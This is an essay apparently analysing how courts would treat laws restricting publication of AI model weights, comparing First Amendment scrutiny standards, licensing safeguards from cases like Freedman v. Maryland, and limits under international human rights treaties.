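In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Rozenshtein and fellow law professor Doni Bloomfield argue that weights are almost never anyone's expression, but that people use AI systems as tools for expression, so a safety law can burden speech indirectly. They think courts should require the government to justify such a law, but not under the strictest standard.

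They expected an early version of California's SB 1047 to pass intermediate scrutiny because it restricted weights based on what a model could do, and because preventing mass casualties is an important purpose. They compared it to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought. Such a ban stops protesters from burning effigies, but it is constitutional because its purpose is to prevent wildfires, not protests.

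Under their position, a developer could still win. If regulators rejected safety certificates without reading them, or set a standard they intended nobody to meet, the rule would no longer fit its purpose. A law against AI systems that criticise the government would also fail. A court seems most likely to adopt the middle position, because the judge could rule without deciding exactly what weights are. The judge could assume that weights have some protection, as the Supreme Court did with TikTok, and then examine the law.

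The weak point of this argument is the claim that a safety rule has nothing to do with what a model says. The claim is convincing for a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself, where the danger comes from the model's actions, but less so for a model that explains how to make a pathogen, where the danger comes from information that a person reads and uses. A developer could argue that a rule covering the second kind of model depends on the content of its answers and deserves strict scrutiny.

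The government could defend restrictions on publishing weights by citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train foreign terrorist groups in peaceful uses of international law. The restriction depended on what the speakers said, and the justices examined it closely but deferred heavily to the government on national security. But the ban covered only speech coordinated with listed groups, whereas someone who publishes weights makes them available to everyone and may have no contact with any terrorist.

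### A licence to publish under three standards

Suppose Congress requires a licence to publish the weights of any model that scores above 50 on a 100-point scale of dangerous help with cyberattacks, measured with the model's safeguards removed. A company in Texas wants to publish a model that scores 70, and the licensing agency refuses. If the company sues, the outcome may depend on the highest-scoring model already public. The refusal denies attackers a gain of 25 points if that model scores 45, but only 2 points if it scores 68.

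If weights have no First Amendment protection, the government needs only a rational link between the rule and a legitimate purpose. A court would probably uphold the refusal in either case, even if the public benefit were small. The company could still argue that the agency had misread the statute or tested the wrong model.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the government needs evidence. The judges in Junger's case repeated the Supreme Court's requirement that the harms be "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule reduce them directly and materially. Officials could cite the working attacks on Firefox that GLM-5.3 produced, and tests that show what a 25-point gain would let an attacker do. The company might propose a staged release instead, but the government wouldn't have to choose the least restrictive option. If the gain were only 2 points, the government would have trouble showing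 that the refusal made anyone safer. It could cite Corley's case, in which the program was already public, but the order in that case protected identifiable films from a tool made to unlock them.

The company's alternatives would matter much more under strict scrutiny, because the government would have to explain why a delay, a release to approved researchers or penalties for misuse would not be enough. It could answer that penalties cannot recall a file after its release. The company would also ask why Congress did not restrict closed models with the same score, and the government would answer that their developers can watch for misuse and ban users. A refusal could survive if tests showed a severe danger and no milder measure would work, but it would be unlikely to survive if it only prevented a gain of 2 points.

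| Standard | What the government must show | Likely result if the best public model scores 45 | Likely result if it scores 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No First Amendment protection | A rational link to a legitimate purpose | The refusal stands | The refusal probably stands |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A real danger, a material reduction in it, and no substantial excess burden on speech | The refusal probably stands | Uncertain, with a good chance for the company |
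| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and no less restrictive means that would work | The refusal might stand on strong evidence | The company probably wins |

The statute would be harder to defend under either of the last two standards if it also covered papers, training code or small research models. A release ban with no test would also be harder to defend, because the developer of a harmless model could point to testing as a cheap alternative.

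### Safeguards for developers who need permission

Even a licensing rule with a good purpose can be unconstitutional if it gives officials too much discretion. The leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), began when Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore in 1962 without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, who would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because an exhibitor could wait too long for a decision and had no assurance of a quick hearing in court.

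The safeguards for licensing described earlier come mainly from this case. The Ninth Circuit noted that judges disagree about one of them, the requirement that the censor go to court and prove its case. Some Supreme Court justices have thought the government needn't start the lawsuit when applicants have strong reasons to sue. A large AI company has those reasons and can afford lawyers, but a volunteer group that wants to publish a modified model may not.

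Whether all these safeguards would apply to weights is also uncertain. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large gatherings in a park without following *Freedman*'s procedure, because the rule did not depend on what people said there. A government could argue that the same is true of a licensing rule based on a model's hacking ability. Even if a court agreed, the licensing agency would need standards clear enough for a court to review its decisions.

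Vagle recommends including First Amendment protections in any licensing scheme for weights, whatever courts eventually decide about their status. This is sensible because the safeguards cost the government little compared with losing the whole scheme years later. For the Texas company, Congress could publish the danger threshold and give the agency 45 days from the date it receives a complete set of tests. To refuse, the agency would have to ask a judge within those 45 days, and the judge would have another 30. The company would then wait at most

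45 + 30 = 75 days

for a first ruling, although appeals could take longer.

Setting a review deadline is harder for weights than for films. The state might still withdraw a film from cinemas after a censor misses the deadline, but nobody can recover weights once a company has published them. However, an agency that could extend every review until it was certain would have an indefinite veto, like the President's in Bernstein's case. Congress could let a judge grant one short extension when the agency shows that a particular test is unfinished.

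Secrecy creates a similar conflict, because a company can't challenge a score without knowing how the agency calculated it. If the test questions have to stay secret, the agency could still show them to a judge and to the company's security-cleared lawyers, though the judge would probably need an independent expert to understand them.

### A worldwide ban under international human rights law

American courts would apply the same limits to a law that carried out a treaty, because a treaty can't override the Constitution. Other countries would judge a ban mainly under their own constitutions and human rights treaties. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart "information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers". The United States has ratified the covenant, but Americans generally can't sue under it. China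 has signed but not ratified it. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives similar protection in 46 countries, and people can complain to the European Court of Human Rights after trying their national courts.

The European court has interpreted the right to share information broadly. In 2013 it accepted that Article 10 covered two founders of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing website, although it rejected their complaint because Sweden had good reason to punish them for helping people infringe copyright. A developer in Paris could therefore argue that Article 10 covers publishing weights without showing that anyone can read them. It would be harder to show that the ban was unjustified.

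Both treaties allow restrictions that have a basis in law, serve a permitted aim and are necessary. The law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. A treaty that banned publishing the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would meet this clarity requirement fairly easily, if it also defined derivatives. MIRI's draft treaty has a clause against activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, which would be harder to defend because a developer couldn't reliably tell whether publishing a model counted.

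Governments could more easily show that a ban has a permitted aim. Both treaties list national security and health among the reasons for restricting expression, and preventing a biological attack clearly qualifies. Protecting an American lead in AI or a company's market share would not qualify by itself, so a government that wanted a ban for those reasons would have to show that it also served a listed aim.

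The outcome would probably depend on whether the restriction is necessary. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, expects a government to identify the precise threat and show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and that threat. It also asks whether a less intrusive measure would work. The European court requires a "pressing social need" and leaves national authorities some room for judgement, but it examines bans imposed before publication especially carefully.

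One weakness of a compute limit under this test is that it would block a large model that is good at translation but useless for weapons, even if evaluators had shown that nobody could make it dangerous. Governments could answer that tests miss too much and that one mistake would be irreversible. This is a better argument for a short ban, while evaluators improve their methods, than for a permanent one. A treaty that let developers earn an exemption through testing would be much easier to justify, though it would no longer be a pure release ban.

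Weights that are already public would be the hardest to ban. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on British injunctions that stopped newspapers from printing material from *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoirs. It accepted the injunctions while the material was still mostly secret, but found that keeping them after the book came out in the United States violated Article 10. A European developer could make the same argument about a model that anyone can download from abroad. The government would have to reply that removing a file from major platforms still reduces misuse, whereas an injunction cannot make published information secret again.

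Both human rights treaties also let governments suspend some rights during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation requires. A cyberattack that was disabling hospitals might justify an immediate order to take a model offline, but it would not justify a permanent worldwide ban. Governments that agreed to such a ban by treaty would therefore have to meet the ordinary test of necessity.
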